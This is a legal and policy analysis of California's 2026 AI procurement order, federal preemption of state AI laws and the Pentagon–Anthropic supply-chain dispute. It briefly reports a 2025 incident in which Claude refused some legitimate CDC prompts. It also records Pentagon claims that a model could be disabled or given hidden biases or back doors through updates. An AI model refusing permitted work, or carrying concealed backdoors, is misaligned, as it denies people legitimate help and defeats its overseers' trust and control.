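# California's AI procurement order (N-5-26) and the federal push to preempt state AI laws

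## Background: federal preemption and state purchasing

On 20 March 2026, the Trump White House released its *National Policy Framework* (the Framework), which asks Congress to override many state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). On 30 March, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26* (the Order), which directs state agencies to recommend new certifications for companies that want to do business with the state.

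A state can deal with an AI company as a regulator, by making rules for everyone who operates in its territory, or as a customer, by attaching conditions to the money it spends. The Framework is mostly about states as regulators, while Newsom's Order relies on California's position as a very large customer. Through its contracts, California might be able to keep imposing requirements that Congress could soon forbid it to impose by regulation. Whether it can depends partly on what federal law can displace and partly on how California's purchasing works.

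### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which gives federal law priority over conflicting provisions in state constitutions and statutes. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for lawmakers, sorts the Supreme Court's preemption cases by how Congress shows its intent to displace state law.

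In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute that federal law overrides state law. The federal vehicle safety act, for instance, bars states from enforcing motor vehicle safety standards that differ from the federal ones.

Field preemption needs no such sentence. A court infers from the density of federal rules, or from the strength of the federal interest, that Congress left the states no room, and then even a state rule that agrees with federal law has to go. Nuclear safety is one such field. Its borders are narrower than they look, and a California law tested them. The state had made the construction of new nuclear plants depend on a state agency's finding that there was adequate storage and disposal for spent fuel. In 1983 the Supreme Court let the law stand, because California's concern was the economics of nuclear power and not radiation safety. (In 2019 a majority of the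 justices confined that sort of inquiry into a state's motives to laws that touch a core federal power.)

Under conflict preemption, federal law overrides a state law if it is impossible to obey both. In the Court's example, no seller could comply if federal law forbade the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbade the sale of those with less than 8%. Federal law also overrides a state law that stands as an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve, although the Court has warned judges against a "freewheeling judicial inquiry" into whether a state law is merely in tension with federal aims.

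Under floor preemption, Congress sets a minimum standard that displaces weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in force. For example, under the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a state law that gives consumers greater protection does not count as inconsistent with the act. The vehicle safety act's preemption clause, by contrast, displaces both stricter and weaker state standards.

Congress often includes a savings clause in a preemptive statute, listing the state laws that the statute leaves in force. These clauses can protect less than a reader would expect. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court relied partly on a savings clause in the vehicle safety act to hold that the act did not expressly preempt state common-law claims against a carmaker. But it held that federal law preempted the claims by implication, and that the savings clause placed no special burden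 on those arguing for implied preemption. Adkins and colleagues add that the outcome in such cases depends heavily on the exact wording of the statute. So it is hard to judge how much a promise to spare some class of state laws would protect until Congress has drafted it.

A federal statute can preempt state law, and so can a federal regulation if the agency had the authority to issue it. The Constitution can also invalidate a state law directly, most plausibly one that favors in-state companies over outsiders. A president's order cannot do any of this by itself. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 (the December order) on 11 December 2025 to direct federal agencies against state AI laws. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) argues that such an order announces policy and instructs officials but does not preempt state law, though its threat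 to withhold federal grants could still discourage some states from legislating. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) adds that Congress has not given the president the power to preempt state AI rules.

The Framework is a recommendation to Congress and has even less force. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a non-binding list that contains no directives even for the executive branch. According to the National Law Review's *The White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), published the day the Framework was released, it changed none of companies' existing obligations. When Newsom signed the Order ten days later, neither the December order nor the Framework had displaced any California statute.

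### The attempts of 2025

Congress can preempt state AI laws, which the president cannot do, and Republican leaders in Congress tried to do so twice in 2025. State legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year, many of them, according to their sponsors, because the federal government had not acted. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) recounts both attempts.

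The earlier one was a provision in the budget bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. It would have banned state and local regulation of AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort, argued that state regulation would hold back market growth. In June its backers tied the measure to a $42.45 billion federal broadband program, using grant money as both an incentive and a penalty, and the final revision tried to exempt state laws on children's online safety, according to Bullock. Despite these changes, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, which state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators had opposed.

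Despite the lopsided vote, the idea was back within months. In November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said his colleagues were looking to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which often carries unrelated measures. Trump endorsed the effort the next day and called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan that nobody could argue the measure had anything to do with defense.

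Congress left the language out despite heavy pressure from the White House and the technology industry. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) counted this as the administration's second major defeat of the year on the issue. Democrats resisted, and so did some Republican governors and Trump supporters, who saw the White House's approach as a gift to AI companies at the expense of states' rights.

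The December order then directed two White House advisers to draft a legislative proposal, which became the Framework. Congress had already rejected preemption twice by the time it received the Framework, which is a reason to doubt that it would pass a statute quickly. The rejections are weaker evidence that it never would, because both attempts put preemption in a larger bill, and some members may have objected to that approach as much as to preemption itself.

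### How California buys technology

The Order gives most of its work to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) and two departments within it, the Department of Technology (CDT) and the Department of General Services (DGS). As CalMatters' *SB 892* (2024) summarizes the law, CDT makes or supervises contracts for information technology (IT) projects, and DGS does the same for all other IT goods and services. Roughly, CDT would handle a new system for processing benefit claims, and DGS would handle a batch of ordinary software licenses. CDT also houses the Office of Information Security, which California's state budget describes as the state's primary authority for protecting its information and systems.

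DGS delegates buying authority to agencies that have shown they can buy competently, according to the account of existing law in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 892* (2024). The legislature also wants these purchases made "within a competitive framework", with a procedure for hearing protests from bidders. A governor who dislikes a company therefore cannot simply tell departments to exclude it, because the reason for excluding a bidder has to fit the procurement statutes.

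A competitive purchase begins with a solicitation, a document in which the state describes what it needs, sets conditions for bidders and explains how it will choose among them. One common form, the request for proposals, is slow. It took an average of between 185 and 241 days in each of the last three fiscal years, according to the California Department of Technology's *Statewide Information Technology Annual Report 2024-2025* (2026). The winning bidder then signs a contract, much of which is not open to negotiation. A standard contract term is a clause that the state uses in every contract of a given type, such as a right to terminate if the supplier commits a serious breach.

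The effect of a demand depends on where in this sequence it appears. A condition in the solicitation determines who can compete. A contract term binds the winning supplier for the length of the contract and gives the state a remedy if the supplier breaks it. A vendor certification, a supplier's signed statement about its policies and safeguards, could work in either place, and it has more force if the contract repeats its promises.

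Governors have long used executive orders to manage this system. The California Department of Technology lists the orders that concern IT and defines them as policy directives to state agencies. A 2002 order barred contracts above $100,000 without competitive bidding, and a 2019 order required agencies to develop a new, iterative way of buying. These orders bind the officials who do the buying, so they affect a company only if it wants to sell to the state.

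California's total spending of this kind is hard to pin down. State agencies must send CDT a summary of their actual and projected IT costs every year, under a provision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 11546.2*. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2014), the legislature's fiscal adviser, put the statewide total at $2.2 billion for the 2012–13 fiscal year. That sum covers telecommunications, IT goods and services, the state's data center and the development and upkeep of its systems, but excludes higher education. GovTech's *Tracking the Spend*, which used DGS data, reports that the ten departments with the largest bills spent $1.13 billion on IT services alone in 2022–23. These figures suggest that California spends billions of dollars a year on technology, but they don't show how much of that goes to AI.

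### The 2023 order and its guidelines

California began setting terms for its own AI purchases well before March 2026. On 6 September 2023, Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23 on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. According to the California Department of Technology, the order called for a report on the uses and risks of these tools in state government, as well as risk analysis, procurement guidelines, workforce training and "sandboxes" (closed environments where departments could try the tools).

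Newsom listed the results in the Order's opening recitals. His administration had issued guidelines, policies and procedures for public bodies on buying generative AI, using it and providing the required training. It had also published guidelines for judging how the tools affect marginalized and vulnerable communities, and launched pilot projects to reduce highway congestion, make roads safer, improve customer service, speed up the approval of rebuilding permits and detect fires.

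Training is the best-documented part of N-12-23, which required the state to offer it by July 2024, although none existed and the budget contained no money for it. Several AI vendors donated courses, which filled within 24 hours of posting, and the California Department of Technology counted 5,220 participants in its annual report. The arrangement was quick and cheap, but it also meant that companies selling AI products were helping to teach the state's workforce about them.

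The guidelines were instructions from the administration to its own departments, and the legislature tried to enact firmer rules. Senate Bill 892, by State Senator Steve Padilla, dealt with automated decision systems, software that makes or heavily shapes decisions about matters such as jobs, benefits or parole. It passed the Senate 37–0. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2024 would have required CDT to adopt a procurement standard by regulation. The standard would have included a risk assessment that examined where a system's data came from, procedures for monitoring incidents, an analysis of human oversight and a list of uses for which the state would not buy such systems. Contracts would have needed matching clauses, including a right to terminate for a significant breach. Padilla said he wanted to "use California's purchasing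 power to influence the development of appropriate standards" for these systems.

The committee's analysis recorded no opposition in July. By September the Security Industry Association, a trade group, had written to the governor complaining that the bill would impose blanket requirements on purchases of almost any modern software. Newsom vetoed it on 20 September 2024. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 892 Veto Message* (2024), he said he shared the bill's author's commitment to the safe use of AI and pointed to a law he had signed the year before that required an inventory of the state's high-risk systems. According to the Security Industry Association's *Update on California AI Measures* (2024), he objected that the bill would disrupt IT modernization already under way, delay critical projects and make them more expensive, and that the budget had not provided for its costs. The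 bill would have required every state contract for an automated decision system to meet the new standard from 1 January 2027.

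## What the Order directs and what it leaves voluntary

Newsom's Order is milder than SB 892, the procurement bill he vetoed eighteen months earlier. Newsom told his agencies to send him proposals instead of writing a binding standard into contracts, and every operative clause is an instruction to state officials. Most clauses have a 120-day deadline, though Clause 2, on federal supply chain risk designations, has no deadline. *California Publishes Executive Order on AI*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, gives the 120-day date as 28 July 2026.

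### Clause 1: certifications

Newsom gave DGS and CDT the job of recommending "new certifications that may be incorporated into state contracting processes", in the words of the text from the California Governor's Office. The certifications would work by "allowing" companies that seek the state's business to "attest to and explain their policies and safeguards" against misuse of their technologies. The clause names three kinds of misuse and leaves room for others:

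- the exploitation or distribution of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent
- the use of models that display harmful bias, or that lack governance to reduce the risk of it
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, the right to vote, human autonomy and freedom from unlawful surveillance, detention or discrimination

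Under clause 1, the certifications only "may" enter state contracting, so the governor can receive a finished proposal and decline to use it. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects Newsom to decide whether and how to use the departments' recommendations. A certification must also be consistent with existing procurement statutes and regulations, so DGS and CDT could not use the clause to propose one that needs a change in the law.

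Read literally, "allowing" makes the answers optional, so the state could satisfy the clause with a form that a company fills in only if it thinks the answers will help its bid. The word could also be loose drafting for a requirement, since a compulsory form also allows bidders to explain themselves. The text fits both readings and left the choice to DGS and CDT.

The clause also sets no minimum standard for the safeguards. A company would only have to attest that it has a policy and explain it, and Newsom left "harmful bias" and "human autonomy" undefined. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) notes that even the item on bias concerns governance and safeguards and does not mandate particular model outputs. Ropes & Gray calls the whole approach self-certification rather than prescriptive regulation.

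Clause 1 refers to companies' "technologies" without mentioning AI, and only the word "models" in the item on bias points to AI in particular. The Order's recitals are almost entirely about generative AI, so the departments would probably start there, but the wording could also cover a maker of surveillance cameras. Ropes & Gray lists the clause's scope among the open questions, along with how much documentation a company would have to supply and whether a third party would have to validate it. The clause applies only to future contracts. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that Newsom did not tell agencies to re-evaluate the contracts they already had.

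### Clause 3: contractor responsibility

Clause 3 concerns the contractor responsibility rules, which are the rules for judging whether a company is fit to hold a state contract. Newsom asked GovOps to recommend any reforms to them that would stop state bodies from doing business with a company "judicially determined" to have broken the law by undermining people's privacy or civil liberties. The reforms could extend to the state's powers to suspend a company or declare it ineligible. Clause 3 lacks the proviso about existing statutes, so GovOps was free to recommend that the legislature change the law. Like clause 1, it covers more than AI companies, so a security firm or a carmaker could also lose its eligibility if a court had ruled against it on these grounds.

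The clause applies only when a court has made a finding against a company. A newspaper exposé or a regulator's complaint that has not reached judgment is not enough. On the plain wording, a settlement in which the company admits nothing would not count either, which could let a company with a poor record avoid exclusion by settling. Cleary Gottlieb describes a situation in which GovOps itself "finds a company out of compliance" with anti-discrimination protections, but the clause leaves that finding to judges.

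Alston & Bird, another law firm, worries that the test could disqualify too many companies. California has many statutes that arguably concern privacy or civil liberties, and an active plaintiffs' bar, so any company there can expect some litigation. If a single adverse judgment under one of these statutes disqualified a supplier, the state might have to stop buying from large technology companies it depends on, but a rule that counted only grave or repeated violations might exclude almost nobody. GovOps would have to decide which violations count, whether a judgment under appeal counts, how long an exclusion lasts and whether a parent company is responsible for its subsidiary's violations, and the Order gives no guidance on any of these questions.

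Rival bidders would have a reason to enforce such a rule. Pillsbury's *California Executive Order N-5-26* notes that if an agency failed to exclude an ineligible company, another vendor might have grounds to protest the award. That would give the clause more practical force than clause 1, since only the state has an obvious interest in reading the answers to that one.

### Clauses 4 and 5: the state's own use of AI

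Clause 4 is about the state as a user of generative AI. GovOps, working with CDT, DGS, the human resources department and the Office of Data and Innovation (which helps other departments use data and technology), had 120 days to:

- give employees access to vetted generative AI tools
- share good practice in buying and adopting AI
- update the State Digital Strategy
- pilot an application or website that organizes government services by life event, such as finding a job or recovering from a disaster
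- expand staff training
- publish a data minimization toolkit, to help departments collect and keep less personal information

The toolkit has the most direct bearing on vendors, because Newsom wanted it to include special contract provisions.

Clause 5 directed CDT to issue guidance on how departments should watermark images and video that AI has generated or significantly altered, using visible or hidden marks to identify them. The guidance had to follow the California AI Transparency Act, which became operative in August 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) reports. The Act applies to generative AI systems with more than a million users. According to Ropes & Gray, their developers must offer free tools for detecting AI-generated content and include visible or hidden disclosures in it. A developer that licenses its system to another company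 must also require that company by contract to preserve the disclosure feature. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, the developer must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the feature. The Act binds companies, while the guidance in clause 5 advises state departments on their own images and video.

### Recommendation, certification, contract term, regulation

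Summaries of the Order often don't distinguish between four legal forms that have very different effects. Suppose California wants AI companies to test their products for bias.

The idea is a recommendation in a memo from DGS and CDT to the governor. It does not bind anyone, including the governor.

A certification is a signed statement, such as "we test every version of our product for bias before release", and the supplier is accountable for its truth. A company that refuses to sign cannot compete if the state requires the certification for bidding, but if signing is optional, the company might lose only a few points in the evaluation, or none.

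As a contract term, it obliges the supplier to keep testing. If the supplier stops, the state can use its contract remedies without having to prove that anyone lied.

A regulation would also apply to companies that sell nothing to the state, as the AI Transparency Act does. A company can avoid a contract term by not selling to the state, but to avoid the Act it would have to leave the California market or fall below the threshold of a million users. The state can also penalize a company for violating a regulation even if the state has bought nothing from it and lost no money.

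The Order produces only recommendations. Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) also distinguishes the Order from "generally applicable legal obligations", but predicts that the requirements will work as "de facto regulatory obligations" for companies that want access to California's public sector. That seems right for a company that depends on government contracts, but one that earns little from the state can refuse its conditions of sale.

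### Where summaries go further than the text

Much of the coverage described obligations that did not yet exist. On the day of the signing, Méndez (2026) reported for Reuters in *California AI order requires firms seeking state contracts to have safeguards* that the Order "requires" firms seeking state contracts to provide safeguards against misuse. Cleary Gottlieb's alert, in its full title, describes the Order as "imposing" new certification and compliance requirements on state contractors. Akin Gump describes certification criteria "requiring AI vendors" to attest to their safeguards, but also notes that the Order lacks the force of law. The law firm Wiley wrote in *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* (2026) that Newsom directed the two departments to "implement" new obligations, when he had directed them to recommend certifications.

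Baker Botts makes the broadest claim, referring to agency actions that "will bind companies operating GenAI within the state". Binding those companies would be regulation, but Clause 1 concerns companies that want to sell to the state, and a company can operate in California without doing so.

Other firms qualify the requirement. DLA Piper's *California Governor issues Executive Order on AI procurement standards* (2026) says companies "would be required" to attest under the future certifications, and Ropes & Gray uses the same phrase. Pillsbury writes that companies "will need to attest", then explains near the end that the Order does not currently impose binding requirements on them. These are reasonable predictions of what DGS and CDT would recommend, because an optional certification would change little, but they treat attestation as mandatory when the Order leaves that open. Industry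 Insider's *Newsom Issues New Executive Order on Generative AI* is closer to the Order's wording, reporting that the departments would recommend changes that "would allow" AI companies to explain their policies.

The governor's press release, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (Governor of California, 2026), begins by accurately describing an order to "explore" stronger standards, but the same sentence goes on to "ensuring that companies demonstrate responsible policies and meet rigorous privacy and security standards". The release does not use the word "require" when it describes what suppliers must do, but it gives much the same impression. It also describes contracting processes that "vet companies based in part on how they attest" to their safeguards. This is some evidence that Newsom's office expected the answers to affect who wins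 contracts, which favors the stronger reading of "allowing". However, the release has no legal force, and the departments were working from the Order.

The Order ends with a disclaimer that it creates no rights or benefits enforceable against the state, its agencies or its employees. A civil liberties group could not sue DGS under the Order for missing the July deadline, and a losing bidder could not use it to have a competitor excluded. The disclaimer protects the state. Companies have no obligations under the Order because none of its clauses imposes any, although DLA Piper quotes the disclaimer in explaining why they have no immediate obligations.

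### An example: a chatbot company bids

A small company that wants to sell a state department a chatbot that answers questions about unemployment benefits would face some paperwork even without the Order. The State Administrative Manual, the rulebook for departments, already requires compliance with generative AI procurement policies and disclosures, according to the California Department of Technology's *Summary of Changes to the State Administrative Manual*.

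The department also has to assess the risk. *PS 033*, a California Department of Technology (CDT) notice on buying generative AI tools, requires departments under the governor's authority to keep the assessment on file if the use is low-risk. If the use is moderate-risk or high-risk, the department must send the assessment to CDT and wait for a reply before going ahead. High-risk uses also require a consultation. A chatbot that summarizes meeting notes might count as low-risk, but one that tells people whether they qualify for benefits probably would not.

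A certification under clause 1 would add a form to a company's bid. No official form is public, so this example is a guess. The company might attest that its chatbot blocks requests for illegal sexual content, that staff test each new version for errors that affect Spanish speakers more than others, and that it gives transcripts to the police only under a court order. It would add a page or two explaining how each safeguard works, and an executive would sign the form.

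The Order does not require any particular official to check whether the answers are true. The department's purchasing staff would presumably check that the form was complete, and the people scoring the bids would read the explanations if the solicitation gave them weight. CDT might also see them if it was already reviewing the risk assessment. Closer checks could come after the award. The State of California's *Contract monitoring and evaluation of GenAI technology* tells contract managers to check continuously for inaccuracies, fabricated content and bias, with help from a subject matter expert assigned by the department. If the vendor adds or changes generative AI features after the award, someone must report this to the department's chief information officer for a new risk assessment. A contract manager who finds the chatbot giving wrong answers in Spanish would have good reason to reopen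 the form.

Suppose the company signed the form without running the Spanish tests, won the contract and has been sending monthly invoices. Pillsbury expects the state to hold such companies to account through fraud or California False Claims Act actions, and Ropes & Gray also sees exposure under existing laws on false claims and fraud in government contracting. In a false claims case, the state would broadly argue that the company sought public money based on a statement it knew was false, or was reckless about, and that the statement mattered to the state's decision to pay. The test logs, or their absence, would be the obvious evidence. In an ordinary fraud case, the state would argue that the company deceived it into signing the contract.

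If the company did run the tests but they missed the problem, Spanish speakers would still get bad answers, but the certification would be true and there would be no false claim. The state would then have a remedy only if the contract covered the chatbot's performance. The wording of the form also matters. "We test each version in Spanish before release" is either true or false, but a court could hardly find that "we are committed to fairness" was a lie. A commentary in Industry Insider makes the related objection that a certification might ask vendors to attest that their AI does not display harmful bias, but cannot guarantee this on its own.

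So liability for false statements punishes dishonesty but not weak safeguards. If the company had admitted that it did no Spanish testing, it would have risked losing the bid only if the state had decided to score the answer. For the certifications to improve safeguards, DGS and CDT would have to do more than clause 1 requires and recommend minimum standards, or at least a way to reward better answers.

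### What the agencies had delivered by December 2026

The clearest result is the pilot under clause 4, AskCA, an AI assistant that helps people find state and local services. Newsom introduced it on 9 September 2026, six weeks after the deadline. *Government, made easier. Governor Newsom introduces AskCA, a new AI-powered tool* (Governor of California, 2026) presents it as "delivering on" the March order. The Office of Data and Innovation built AskCA's knowledge base with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and tested the prototype with more than 140 fire recovery leaders and survivors of the Altadena wildfire, among others. It then invited adult Californians to sign up as testers. The human resources department planned to use the same engine from 30 September to match job seekers' resumes with state jobs.

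The data minimization toolkit is also online. California Office of Data and Innovation's *Data minimization 101* tells departments not to collect information unless they need it and will use it. The main page, California Office of Data and Innovation's *Data minimization and privacy toolkit*, advises teams that need to make sure their vendors meet privacy expectations to build data minimization into contracts. The page matches what clause 4 called for, but it has no date and does not mention the Order, so the office may have started it before the Order.

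Web searches found no watermarking guidance, vendor certifications or published recommendations from DGS and the California Department of Technology (CDT). A list of CDT's web pages from 30 July 2026, two days after the deadline, also includes no watermarking guidance, and the only certification on it concerns website accessibility. The latest revision summaries it lists for the State Administrative Manual and CDT's information management manual date from February 2026, before Newsom signed the Order. The list does include an alert about Poppy, the state's own AI tool for government use, and the purchasing process for office AI tools. Both fit clause 4's aim of giving employees access to vetted tools, but their titles do not connect them to the Order. CDT may have added relevant pages after 30 July.

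DGS and CDT may have delivered their recommendations privately, and GovOps its proposals on contractor responsibility, because the Order directed them to submit their work to the governor but not to publish it. Newsom had a good opportunity to report progress on 18 September, when he signed another order on AI, Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). In its recitals he listed what his administration had produced in response to the 2023 order, but for the March order he only repeated his instructions.

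Newsom's administration was also able to publish recommendations quickly under the September order, which gave GovOps until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. Newsom announced the results on 18 November, with a link to the full report, in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The proposals listed there do not include vendor certifications. The silence about the March recommendations could mean that they were late, that they were too modest to advertise, or that the governor was still deciding what to do with them. There is no public sign that any certification under clause 1 was in use by early December 2026.

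## The federal contracting dispute behind the Order

Newsom did not name a federal dispute or a company in the Order. His closest reference was a recital listing mass surveillance among the risks of misusing generative AI. His office was more pointed in its press release, which referred to the Trump administration's "recent contracting missteps" and its "attempts to require companies to violate their users' privacy and civil rights". In the same release, Newsom accused others in Washington of "creating contracts in the shadow of misuse".

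The release doesn't identify the contracts. Readers have generally taken the phrase to mean the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Less than four weeks before Newsom signed the Order, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a federal finding that buying from a company endangers government systems. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Clause 2 of the Order also deals with supply chain risk designations, which would be hard to explain if the phrase referred to something else.

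### The terms each side wanted

The Pentagon and Anthropic had worked together without much trouble before their dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

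Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

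In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's name for the secretary of defense), ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

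Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic also thought that a promise to keep surveillance "lawful" would not rule out the uses it feared because, in its view, AI had changed what was possible in ways that existing law was not written to address.

The Pentagon argued that the military already answers to the law and to elected officials, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either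 of the disputed purposes. If so, the dispute was mainly about who decides how the military may use Claude, rather than about any use it was planning.

If Newsom's office had this dispute in mind, it overstated the case. An "all lawful uses" clause does not require a company to violate anyone's rights. It removes a contractual limit that would matter if the law protected those rights too weakly, which is a real but separate concern.

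### From ultimatum to designation

At the same meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. The two threats seem hard to justify together, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

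Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the requested access. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

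Hegseth then signed formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. One was section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Congress passed that section because it worried that a global IT industry had left the military open to attack through its suppliers. The other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (the 2018 act), which defines risk more broadly. Within days, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

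### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon set out its reasons mainly in a four-page memo of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. He argued that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by restricting the military beyond what the law requires. He also described Claude as a black box controlled by a hostile company, which could disable the model or change its behavior during a war, or build in hidden biases and back doors.

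An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would cause its software to stop working. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael later added that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. A commander could hardly wait for such approval during an operation.

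The government's lawyers also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident showed that a supplier's safeguards can unintentionally interfere with legitimate public work.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful military uses. This concern holds even if the supplier acts in good faith. A department that builds its plans around a model needs to know that the model will work, and a supplier with strong moral views about some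 uses is a less certain source than one without them.

On 17 March, Michael warned in a declaration that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but by 24 March he was discussing only the risk from updates. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it.

The concern about updates is stronger. The military will want newer versions of Claude, and Anthropic decides how to train them. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at a hearing in May, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version, and that the Pentagon chooses when to deploy it. Testing might miss a carefully hidden change, but that is true of any company's model, and the government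 conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models in this respect.

That left the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic in particular, which is hard to take at face value given the administration's conduct. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". In April, according to news reports that the court cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model.

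### Two lawsuits

Anthropic filed cases in two courts on 9 March because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review decisions under the 2018 act. The San Francisco case concerned section 3252 and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
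| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| On 30 March 2026 | Court had granted a preliminary injunction | Designation in force; request to suspend it pending |
| In late 2026 | Court had set the designation aside | Court had upheld the designation; request for rehearing pending |

By the time Newsom signed the Order, only one court had ruled. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction against the section 3252 designation and both online orders. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another supplier. The D.C. Circuit had received all the written arguments on Anthropic's emergency request by 23 March but had not decided it. Newsom's office therefore had some judicial support for calling the affair a misstep, but that support was provisional and covered only one of the two designations.

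On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

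Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had applied section 3252 too broadly. That statute targets covert sabotage, and Anthropic had been open about the terms it wanted. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic.

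Lin also held that the government had exercised sovereign power rather than a customer's contractual power to end a contract or decline to award one. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude over Anthropic's terms, but Hegseth also tried to control whom its other suppliers dealt with. California relies on much the same distinction between buying and governing when it sets conditions for its own suppliers.

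The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions. The majority read the 2018 act as covering the risk that a supplier might manipulate a product to deny its function. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). The majority accepted that Anthropic had no remote kill switch but pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

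Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law applies only if there is deliberate deception. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation. Her worry seems justified, because most AI companies train their own updates and restrict some uses of their products. Under the majority's reading, any of them could be a supply chain risk if it insisted on a restriction that the Pentagon considered unacceptable.

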